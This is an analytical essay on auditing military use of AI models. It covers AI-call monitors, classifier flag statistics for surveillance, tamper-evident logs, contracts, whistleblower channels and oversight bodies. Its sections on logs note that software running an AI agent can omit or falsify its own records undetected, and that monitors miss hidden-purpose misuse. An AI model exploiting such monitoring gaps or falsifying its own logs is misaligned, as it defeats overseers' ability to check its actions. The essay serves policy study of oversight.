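In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor that compared accounts caught 65.8% of coordinated hacking campaigns, while the best monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% with the same rate of false alarms. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. That test had 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a military log would probably have many more.

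Pattern search is a poor way to find a single serious violation. Clio would almost certainly miss an analyst who traced phones for a friend only once. Tamkin and colleagues write that it is not useful for rare events, cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and cannot determine what a user intended.

The method could still appeal to the Pentagon, because a developer might learn about broad patterns of use without reading any secret requests. Outsiders have already used it on civilian data. In a pilot Anthropic described in August 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The teams chose their own research questions, but Anthropic included no data from business customers or from programs that reach Claude through its API, and its staff reviewed every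 group description before sharing it. On a classified network, government officials would insist on doing that review themselves. They could then withhold an embarrassing description by claiming it was secret, and the developer would have no way to tell.

The descriptions may not be safe to release anyway. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summaries of this type can leak private information despite several layers of protection. The outside testers Anthropic hired for the pilot could not identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues do not think this rules out the leaks they found. A leaked description of military work could reveal a planned operation, so the Pentagon would have good reason to keep the descriptions classified and show them only to cleared staff.

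A checker would need more than the descriptions. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch abuse, it drops the rule that hides small groups, and it lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. Without those two changes, a military checker might learn that somebody was compiling files on protesters but not which unit to ask about it.

### Is mass surveillance easier to catch?

Because mass surveillance takes many queries, an imperfect classifier may be good enough to catch it. For this reason, Boaz Barak writes in Windows on Theory that a safety stack "does not need to be perfect" to prevent mass surveillance.

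A rise in flagged requests can point to unlawful use even when the classifier misses most of it. Suppose a unit makes 5,000 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. In a normal month the reviewer sees about 50 flags, and rarely more than 65. Now suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 requests belong to an unlawful surveillance programme, and the classifier catches only 5% of those. The total rises to about 90 flags, which gives the reviewer good reason to call the unit even though the classifier has missed 950 of the programme's requests.

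This works only if surveillance requests are more likely than lawful ones to set off the classifier. If both have a 1% chance, the reviewer sees about 50 flags however much surveillance there is. One reader of a copy of the Windows on Theory post on the forum LessWrong objected that surveillance might look exactly like ordinary data analysis. The reader strongly doubted that OpenAI had even a 50% chance of preventing surveillance if the Pentagon acted in bad faith. Barak agreed that surveillance would require different methods from biological or cyber misuse, but thought OpenAI could follow the same general process of measuring the risk and building safeguards.

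The objection seems right about requests whose purpose is hidden. Repetition helps when a classifier's mistakes are partly random, because each new request is another chance to catch the misuse. But if the classifier misses a request because the deciding fact is in a paper order it can't see, it will miss the next thousand for the same reason. Barak's argument is stronger where the surveillance leaves some trace in the text, such as a long run of questions about people's politics.

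"Mass" can also refer to the number of people watched, and one request can cover millions of them. In Laredo the model wrote a short program that searched every phone in the file, but a monitor that counted requests would have recorded only two. A better monitor would count the records each tool call searched and the people whose details it returned, so the log would have to include both numbers.

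Barak makes this argument only about mass surveillance. It doesn't extend to a single unlawful airstrike, or to a soldier who looks up a former partner once. He also thinks it is too soon to declare success, because OpenAI will be building safeguards for applications it knows less well, and clearances will make that harder. He says OpenAI will start with the least risky and most familiar uses. That would at least give reviewers time to learn how many flags to expect in a normal month.

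### What makes a log trustworthy

None of these methods can find a request that is missing from the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes integrity from completeness, which people often confuse. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry.

Engineers can protect a log against undetected changes with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone independent holds a copy of a later code, they can use it to detect changes to earlier entries. But a log with an intact chain can still omit events or include false ones. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and false additions in logs that the software running an AI agent kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs revealed none of them, while a separate log kept outside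 that software revealed all 28.

Such separate logs are rare. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents, and in every one, only the software that drove the agent wrote the agent's record. When researchers altered some records, even the best reader noticed only half of the changes.

A checker can find missing entries in a usage record by comparing it with a second record that the writer of the first does not control. In the Laredo case, the system that stores the location file could keep its own list of searches. If that list has 40 searches from the model's account in March and the usage record has 37, the checker knows that three are missing and when they happened. The two records should have different administrators, or one person could delete the same searches from both.

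Zhao also says that a claim can be audited only if it comes with a stated policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "No mass domestic surveillance" has none of these. A checker could test a narrower claim, which might be that every search of purchased location data by one command in March had a prior order naming the dataset and a foreign intelligence purpose. If the register of orders was complete, a single search with no order would disprove the claim. To support it, the checker would have to match every search in both logs to an order. If part of the register had disappeared, the verdict on the affected searches should be "undecidable", and Zhao would have the auditor name the missing record.

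For intelligence work, the contract clause that OpenAI published requires the handling of private information to comply with directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". No one can check that from a log that omits the purpose of each search. The user should enter the purpose at the time of the search, because a reason written after an auditor has asked for one proves very little.

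Recent documents list what else to record. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises guidance to record the agent's identity, the human who authorised the work, the data and its classification, the operation, the result of any policy check, and the time, as each event happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the inputs, the outputs, the outcomes and the exact parameters of each tool call. Without the parameters, a log might show that an analyst searched a phone database but not which warehouse the search was about.

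Formal standards for AI logging are developing slowly. Security controls from the US standards agency NIST already cover protecting audit records from alteration and deletion, and separating duties between staff. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026. It will set common requirements and a shared model for the information in logs, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging from December 2027 at the earliest, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. As Zhao points out about the act, requiring a system to keep logs also does not settle which records would prove a particular claim.

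How long to keep the records is harder to settle. Foreign spies would want a log of everything that military users ask, and the log may hold a lot of personal information about the people those users searched for. Zhao suggests that the second record contain only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and storage. The military could delete the full text of routine requests after a set period and keep the user, purpose, dataset and order number for longer. It should keep everything about a flagged request until someone has closed the case. The set period should also depend on how often people will read the log. If an auditor comes once a year and the full text is deleted after 90 days, the auditor can't read the routine requests from the other nine months.

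## What a developer can do after finding a problem

Suppose a cleared OpenAI engineer compares the model's searches with the register of orders and finds that the order behind the Laredo trace covers a different warehouse. That is good evidence of a breach, but somebody still has to act on it. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most drastic. Its speeds are rough estimates because hardly any real cases are public.

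| Response | What allows it | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | Nothing forbids it, but nobody has to answer | Hours or days | The Pentagon may hold the question against the company |
| Refuse or block the request | Control of the model's training or the safety stack | Immediate | Some lawful work stops too |
| Report to the department | Military reporting rules and the contract | Days to months | The department judges its own conduct |
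| Report to a watchdog or Congress | Whistleblower laws, through secure channels | Weeks to years | Risk to the engineer's career |
| Suspend some or all of the service | The contract, and control of the accounts or servers | Hours, once the company decides | Operations may suffer and the government may retaliate |
| End the contract | A termination right, if the company negotiated one | Months | Lost business, and no remedy for past use |

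### What the contract provides

The US government increasingly sets the rules for military AI in private agreements with individual suppliers. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for matters such as domestic surveillance.

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has standard clauses for disputes. A contractor that disagrees with the government must normally keep working and seek relief later under the Contract Disputes Act. The remedy is usually money, and it may come months or years after the event. Money is also a poor remedy when the government crosses a red line. If the Army unlawfully traced 212 phones, the harm would fall on the people who carried them, and OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had lost any money.

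The Pentagon's AI deals may not follow the usual contracting rules. Much of the reporting suggests that they are "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of deal the Pentagon can use for prototypes. Anthropic's July 2025 award was one. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements, so each side has only the dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies it negotiated.

A developer with enough bargaining power could use that freedom to obtain, for example, a right to suspend one unit's access or a promise that a senior military lawyer will answer its questions within three days. But if the agreement doesn't address an issue, the developer has no standard clause to rely on. OpenAI's announcement did not identify the type of agreement. The papers that The Intercept later obtained describe the work of all four developers as building prototypes, which would fit an "other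 transaction".

When a developer supplies the military through an integrator, its rights may come from a commercial agreement with the integrator. For example, if the Army gets the developer's system through Palantir and breaks a rule, the developer may have a claim against Palantir but not against the Army.

### Asking the user

The obvious first step is to ask the user what happened, because many apparent breaches will have innocent explanations. For example, an analyst may have typed the wrong order number. An engineer who works in the same building could clear that up in an afternoon, although the analyst can refuse to discuss an order that the engineer has no need to know about.

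Questions from company leaders have proved much riskier for the company. In his March 2026 case against Anthropic, Emil Michael wrote that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations, and that this compounded the company's "hostile posture". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not show whether the unnamed executive who raised the questions was worried about Claude's ability to do the job or about the morality or legality of the operation. It also noted that Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Judge Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

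The appeals court in Washington took a different view of what appears to be the same episode. In the majority opinion, Judge Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. He wrote that the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Administration officials told Axios that it was unworkable for the military to litigate individual uses with Anthropic "before or after the fact" (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*). Their objection to doing so beforehand is understandable, because it could delay a strike. Questions asked a month later wouldn't cause a delay, but the military might still worry about secrecy or about what the company would do if it disliked the answer.

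A contract could make such questions routine by naming a military lawyer to receive them. The engineer would then be following a procedure both sides had agreed on, and it would be harder to present the question as hostile.

### When the safety stack blocks a lawful use

Blocking a request is the only response that can stop a breach before it happens. A developer can train the model to refuse, even without access to the deployed model, as was the case with Anthropic. It can also use a classifier to intercept requests, but this requires the kind of control that OpenAI says it has. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its deal, because contract terms alone cannot prevent a breach as it happens.

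A safety stack that can block requests will sometimes block lawful ones, because its classifiers would make mistakes even if OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on every point of law. A false alarm rate that sounds very low could still stop hundreds of lawful requests in every million. Someone at a large command would probably have a lawful request blocked in the first week.

Tillipman asks which provision would prevail in a conflict, the developer's control of its safety stack or the military's right to any lawful use. The published extracts of OpenAI's contract do not resolve this. OpenAI could argue that the specific terms about the safety stack take priority over a general statement about lawful purposes, which is a common way to read a contract. The Pentagon could reply that it never agreed to let a classifier block uses that its lawyers consider lawful.

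Hegseth's January memo favours the Pentagon's reading. Besides requiring "any lawful use" language in contracts, it directs the department to choose models whose usage policies would not interfere with lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar rule. Its draft clause would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

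Sam Altman has given staff a more hopeful account. According to Fortune (2026), he told them on the day of the deal that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own safety stack. At a later meeting, which Tillipman describes, he said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On this account, the safety stack depends partly on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals, because the Pentagon could switch to xAI's Grok if it were equally good and refused less.

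Altman also told staff at that meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. But a classifier that blocks a request may amount to such an opinion. If it stops a planner from ranking bridges for an airstrike, OpenAI has affected the operation, even if no one there intended to.

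Control of the stack determines which side has to wait while they settle which provision prevails. If the contract merely forbids a use, the military can go ahead on its own reading of the law, and the developer has to complain afterwards. If the stack blocks the use, the developer's reading holds until the Pentagon persuades the developer to lift the block. One compromise would be a block that a senior officer could override by entering a reason. The operation would go ahead, and an auditor would later find the officer's name and reason in the log.

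### Google's agreement

Google appears to have accepted weaker terms than OpenAI. Its agreement is not public, but The Jerusalem Post carried The Information's account of it, which Reuters could not verify. According to that account, the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

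Because that sentence includes the word "lawful", Google could argue that it has not given up any right to object to an unlawful decision. But the government is the first to judge what is lawful, and Google may not be able to see what was decided or why.

The agreement says that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording has no legal force. In his view, it means that such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead with them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person is involved between identifying a target and firing on it.

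If Bullock is right, Google could not claim a breach even if it had a complete record of the surveillance. On the day of the signing, more than 600 Google employees argued in an open letter to their chief executive that the company should refuse all classified work, because its own representatives could not know how the military used its models on classified networks.

### Reporting to the department

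A developer that finds a breach can report it to the official who manages the contract, the command's lawyers or the Pentagon's general counsel. Unlike a supplier, these people can read the order, question the analyst involved and discipline whoever broke the rules. They can also act within days if the breach is clear, for example if an analyst traced phones for a friend in the sheriff's office.

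The engineer may have a duty to report as well. The Pentagon's law-of-war directive tells contractor personnel who accompany the armed forces to report suspected violations, normally through the chain of command. Separate rules require people in military intelligence units to report "questionable intelligence activities". These channels can handle classified material, so engineers can describe the operation in full, which they couldn't do in an email to OpenAI.

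Complaints work less well if the commander ordered the conduct or the department's lawyers approved it. Tillipman points out that the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". If OpenAI complained that the Army was searching purchased location data on Americans, the Pentagon could reply that its lawyers considered the searches lawful and that nobody had tracked Americans "deliberately". The company would then have to accept the answer or take more drastic action.

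### Whistleblower routes

An engineer who distrusts the department's answer can go outside the chain of command. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4701, a defence contractor may not punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of law or abuse of authority related to a Pentagon contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law protects only reports made to recipients on a fixed list, which includes members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, but not newspapers.

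The law gives no right to disclose classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it. An engineer therefore needs a cleared recipient and a secure way to reach them, such as the inspector general's classified hotline. Mistakes are easy to make, and a lawyer who could prevent one may not have the clearance to hear what the engineer found.

If an employer retaliates, an inspector general can investigate, normally within 180 days. The employee can sue in federal court if the department has provided no remedy after 210 days. Few engineers could comfortably wait that long without a salary. The statute also refers to contracts and grants, so an employer might try to argue that it doesn't cover "other transaction" agreements.

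Work for an intelligence agency falls under different laws. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets an agency's employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In theory, Congress could learn of an unlawful surveillance programme within three weeks.

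This procedure failed in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees. The Office of Legal Counsel, which had approved dragnet surveillance after 2001, advised that the complaint did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it only after the public learned that it existed.

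The definition also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". That exclusion clearly would not cover an analyst's private favour to a sheriff. But an engineer who believed that the Fourth Amendment forbids the government to buy phone records might be told that this was a policy disagreement. Breaking one of OpenAI's red lines would not necessarily meet the definition either, because a use can breach the company's contract and still be legal.

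Other rules forbid officials to revoke a clearance as a reprisal, but courts have been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. An official can also end an engineer's access to a programme without touching the clearance. Even if a report succeeds, the company may learn nothing from it, because an inspector general could confirm the breach in a classified document that the engineer's managers are not allowed to read.

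### Suspending a service: Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best public example of a supplier cutting off a military customer involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit had been using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

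Microsoft had already conducted an internal review of its work for the Israeli military, with help from an outside firm. In May it announced that the review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August reports it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a new review, with technical help from a consultancy.

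Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so the reviewers did not open the recordings and relied instead on the company's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records showed how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using Microsoft's AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the first report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's account.

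Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services, because its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued the rest of its work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The suspension was much narrower than ending the contract, and Microsoft could do this because it ran the service itself.

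Billing records can't show what a customer is storing. They were useful here because the journalists had already described the project and where the data was, so the reviewers knew what to look for. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access. Without those sources, Microsoft might have treated an unusually large storage bill in the Netherlands as ordinary business.

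Microsoft's staff had been closer to the project than its reviewers. The Guardian reported that senior managers had begun to wonder whether some employees in Israel had told the earlier reviewers everything they knew. It also reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, the suspension deprived the unit of a supplier but did not end the surveillance.

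An American developer would find it harder to do what Microsoft did. Billing records might show that one command's use of a model had tripled, but emails about the project would probably be on a classified network where an outside law firm couldn't search them. The developer would also need the technical means to cut off a single unit and a contract that allowed it. Google reportedly gave up the right to do this in its Nimbus contract with Israel.

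### Ending the contract

OpenAI has said that it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, as with any contract. Tillipman doubts that this is much of a safeguard. Termination would take the technology away from every unit, including those that use it properly, and the breach would already have happened. It therefore works better as a threat than as a remedy, but a threat to withdraw the technology from every military hospital and payroll office over one analyst's improper search would not be very convincing.

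The government may also refuse to let the supplier withdraw. According to Washington Post reporting that Tillipman cites, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he warned Anthropic that it would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

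A developer that loses a military contract may lose even more revenue elsewhere. Anthropic's Pentagon award was capped at $200 million, but the company estimated that the full set of measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for nonmilitary work with the Food and Drug Administration.

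### The designation as a deterrent

The Washington ruling makes the stronger responses riskier for every supplier. The statute at issue, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority disagreed and, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts, looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk without a bad motive.

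On that reading, a safety stack that stops a prohibited use seems to fit the definition well, because the developer controls the product in order to deny a use. Judge Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that a contractor would become a risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considered unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, fears that the ruling will let the government use the law to coerce suppliers. Its concern is unsurprising, since it filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but it describes the same consequence as Henderson.

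Judge Lin's ruling offers suppliers some reassurance, because she read the other procurement law as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement about terms. But that law refers to what "an adversary" may do, which is narrower than the "any person" in § 4713. Both judgments could therefore stand, and a supplier would still be exposed under § 4713.

The majority also rejected the argument that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's point that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. A developer may infer that it can safely publish essays about surveillance, but not insist on a contract clause against it.

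The Pentagon signed an agreement that, by OpenAI's description, accepts the company's safety stack, and it would look inconsistent if it called the same safeguards a security risk a year later. But it had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and gave that company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Until the court answers, a cautious general counsel at any developer has good reason to advise against switching anything off.

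### Should a supplier have a veto?

A senior Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the department had only issued lawful orders and that using Anthropic's tools legally would be the military's responsibility, in a report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*. A commander can face a court martial for ordering an unlawful strike, whereas an executive who wrongly blocks a lawful one answers to shareholders. Hegseth argued more aggressively for democratic control when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces.

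The operational argument is also serious. If a model refuses to plan a helicopter's route during a rescue, the crew can't wait while a company lawyer reads the contract. Commanders plan around the tools they expect to have, so even a small chance of refusal may lead them to leave a model out. Katsas gave this concern great weight, and it applies even when the supplier acts in good faith.

Anthropic conceded much of this. Dario Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two exceptions partly on the basis of expertise, writing in a January 2026 email to Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A developer can set such limits without claiming authority over military decisions, just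 as a manufacturer can set a maximum load for a helicopter.

A developer's expertise is a good reason for it to refuse to supply a model for autonomous weapons, where the worry is that the model will make mistakes. It is a weaker reason to refuse surveillance work, which a model might do very well. Anthropic based its objection to surveillance on fundamental rights and on its view that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Any citizen could make these arguments, and a company has no special authority to settle them. But a company is usually free to decline work it thinks is wrong, and Lin observed that the Pentagon is equally free to choose another supplier.

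The claim that legality is the military's responsibility also relies on someone being able to hold the military to it. Courts have often refused to hear surveillance cases, and the legal reasoning behind the government's purchases of data is secret, so a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks that do not depend on the government's interpretation of the law. Tillipman would rather have Congress and the courts decide these questions than leave them to procurement contracts. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

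A single supplier's veto may not prevent much. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observed in February that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because its competitors had been willing to accept all lawful uses. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with those competitors' models. If all the leading developers refused the same use, the effect would be far greater, but the objection that a few companies were making national policy would also be much stronger.

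Much of the disagreement comes from treating all refusals alike. A developer that announces its limits before signing endangers nobody and leaves the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere, but shutting down a model during an operation could get people killed, and the developer would be acting on less information than the commander has. The Laredo case suggests a middle course, in which OpenAI blocks only that one analyst from the location file while a military lawyer checks the order. If the order turned out to be valid, the investigation would have lost a day. The agreement would have to provide for this in advance and give the commander an emergency override.

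## Who can audit from outside and what they can demand

If OpenAI's engineer and the Army's lawyer interpret the Laredo order differently, someone who works for neither organisation has to settle the disagreement. Five US bodies could do this: the Pentagon's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the committees of Congress, the court that approves surveillance under FISA, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. All five were created before the military used language models, so what they can demand depends on general laws about records, spending and surveillance.

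Two European bodies have stronger powers over a narrower field. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees interception, hacking and similar methods. The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, oversees the country's two intelligence services, one of which is military. The table lists each body's formal powers.

| Body | Compel documents | See secret programmes | Interview users | Enter systems | Publish | Stop a use |
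|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Yes | Yes, unless the Secretary forbids it | Yes, with subpoenas only for people outside government | No separate right | Unclassified findings | No |
| GAO | Yes, but cannot enforce this for some intelligence records | Often, but least on intelligence | With the agency's cooperation | No separate right | Unclassified findings | No |
| Congressional committees | Yes, though enforcement is slow | Yes, though a few members alone hear of some programmes | Yes | By agreement | Yes, after a vote | Only by passing a law |
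| FISA court | Yes, in cases before it | FISA surveillance only | Can take testimony | No | After the government declassifies the ruling | Yes, for FISA surveillance |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Yes, within the executive branch | Counterterrorism, except covert action | Yes | No separate right | Unclassified findings | No |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes | Yes, within the commissioner's field | Yes | Yes | Through the prime minister | Can refuse warrants |
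| CTIVD | Yes | Yes, in the two services | Yes, under oath | Yes | Yes, with a secret annex | In some investigations |

Entering a system means that the auditor logs in and searches it directly. An auditor who can only request documents has to know what to ask for, and may never learn that the unit left something out.

### The Pentagon's inspector general

The inspector general has the widest right to documents inside the department. The U.S. Code gives every inspector general "timely access" to all records available to the department that relate to its programmes. This right overrides other laws, except those in which Congress names the inspector general and limits the access. In the Laredo case, the order, the purchase contract, the lawyer's approval and any email to the sheriff would be department records. The inspector general could also ask for the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor,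 which Anthropic could not see, if the Pentagon has kept them.

The inspector general can subpoena records on a company's servers, and a federal court will enforce the subpoena. The inspector general cannot subpoena federal agencies. If an official unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the department, who may have ordered the refusal.

Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon's inspector general can also compel people outside the government to testify, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. The inspector general could subpoena testimony from the engineer who built the Laredo search tool, but not from a civilian analyst on the Army's payroll.

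The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter normally bars department heads from blocking an audit. But it makes an exception for Pentagon audits that require access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary of Defense can forbid the inspector general to start or finish such an audit, read the information or issue a subpoena if the Secretary decides that national security interests make this necessary.

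The exception covers most of the uses that matter here. A target list is a sensitive operational plan, and the Laredo trace was an intelligence matter, at least according to its order. The inspector general could probably audit how the Army uses a model for travel forms, but an audit of how the Army chooses targets could continue only as long as Hegseth allowed it.

If the Secretary vetoes an audit, the inspector general must report the veto to the armed services and oversight committees in Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must send them the reasons within another 30. But an inspector general who expects a veto may decide not to open the audit, and Congress would then receive no notice.

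The inspector general cannot order a unit to stop using a model. The office makes recommendations, and the department has six months to decide how to respond and a year from the report to carry out that decision. If an audit finds reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke federal criminal law, a statute requires the inspector general to tell the attorney general promptly. The office publishes many of its reports but has no authority to release classified information.

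Inspectors general have limited protection from dismissal. The president can remove one for any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and explain why in writing. On 24 January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them without giving that notice, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because the president could give proper notice and remove them again a month later. An acting head ran the Pentagon inspector general's office for most of 2025.

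### The Government Accountability Office

GAO works for Congress, so Hegseth cannot halt its audits. It can open a review on its own, and it must conduct one if either chamber orders it to or a committee with jurisdiction asks. The U.S. Code allows its head, the comptroller general, to inspect any agency record the work requires.

If the Pentagon does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the comptroller general can demand it in writing. The Secretary then has 20 days to hand over the record or explain the refusal. After that, GAO can report the refusal to the president and Congress, and it can sue after another 20 days. A dispute therefore takes at least 40 days to reach a judge, which is much too slow to affect an ongoing operation but fast enough for an audit of one from the previous year.

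GAO has a right to records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but it cannot sue to enforce that right. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that releasing a record would substantially impair the government's operations and that the record falls under one of two exemptions from the freedom of information law. One of these exemptions covers internal deliberations, which often include legal advice. A certification might therefore keep GAO from reading the legal opinion on purchased location data, one of the documents an auditor would most want.

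The intelligence agencies have added their own limits. A 2011 directive requires them to cooperate with GAO but generally to withhold information about collection operations and analysis. GAO is therefore much better placed to examine how the Pentagon bought and tested a model than how an intelligence unit used it.

GAO may have a good way to get records from the AI developers. It can subpoena a company's records if a law or an agreement gives it access to them, except for designated intelligence activities. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, Pentagon prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the comptroller general, who heads GAO, examine the records of the companies involved, although the Pentagon can waive this. The released contract papers describe the AI developers' work as building prototypes. If their agreements include the usual clause, GAO could ask OpenAI for records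 of what its classifiers flagged and who read the flags, if OpenAI holds them.

Auditors could also start with spending, such as the payment to the broker for the Laredo file. Another section of the U.S. Code gives GAO a general duty to audit each agency's financial transactions. However, where officials may approve spending without vouchers, the president can exempt some sensitive intelligence transactions from audit, according to the U.S. Code's *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers*.

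GAO rarely goes to court. In its best-known case, it sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and in 2002 a judge ruled that the comptroller general had no standing. Congress passed a law in 2017 reaffirming GAO's authority to sue for records.

The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them early. This is the strongest job protection of any American auditor discussed here. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting comptroller general.

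### Congressional committees

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses from the Pentagon or from a developer. Companies usually comply, but an executive branch official may refuse and claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. The committee can ask its chamber to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and generally won't if the president has asserted the privilege. Suing to enforce the subpoena is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

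Congress can get records faster by withholding money. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of the boat strikes. Congress could do the same for AI usage records, though it would have to know which records to name.

The government must by law keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the defence committees receive reports on special access programmes. But the Pentagon can limit details of the most sensitive programmes to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, and the president can limit notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their staff do. A senator briefed without staff may have no one to help judge whether a programme's log is complete.

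The majority party in Congress usually controls subpoenas. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat in a Republican Senate, could write to Hegseth about friendly fire and AI but could not make him answer.

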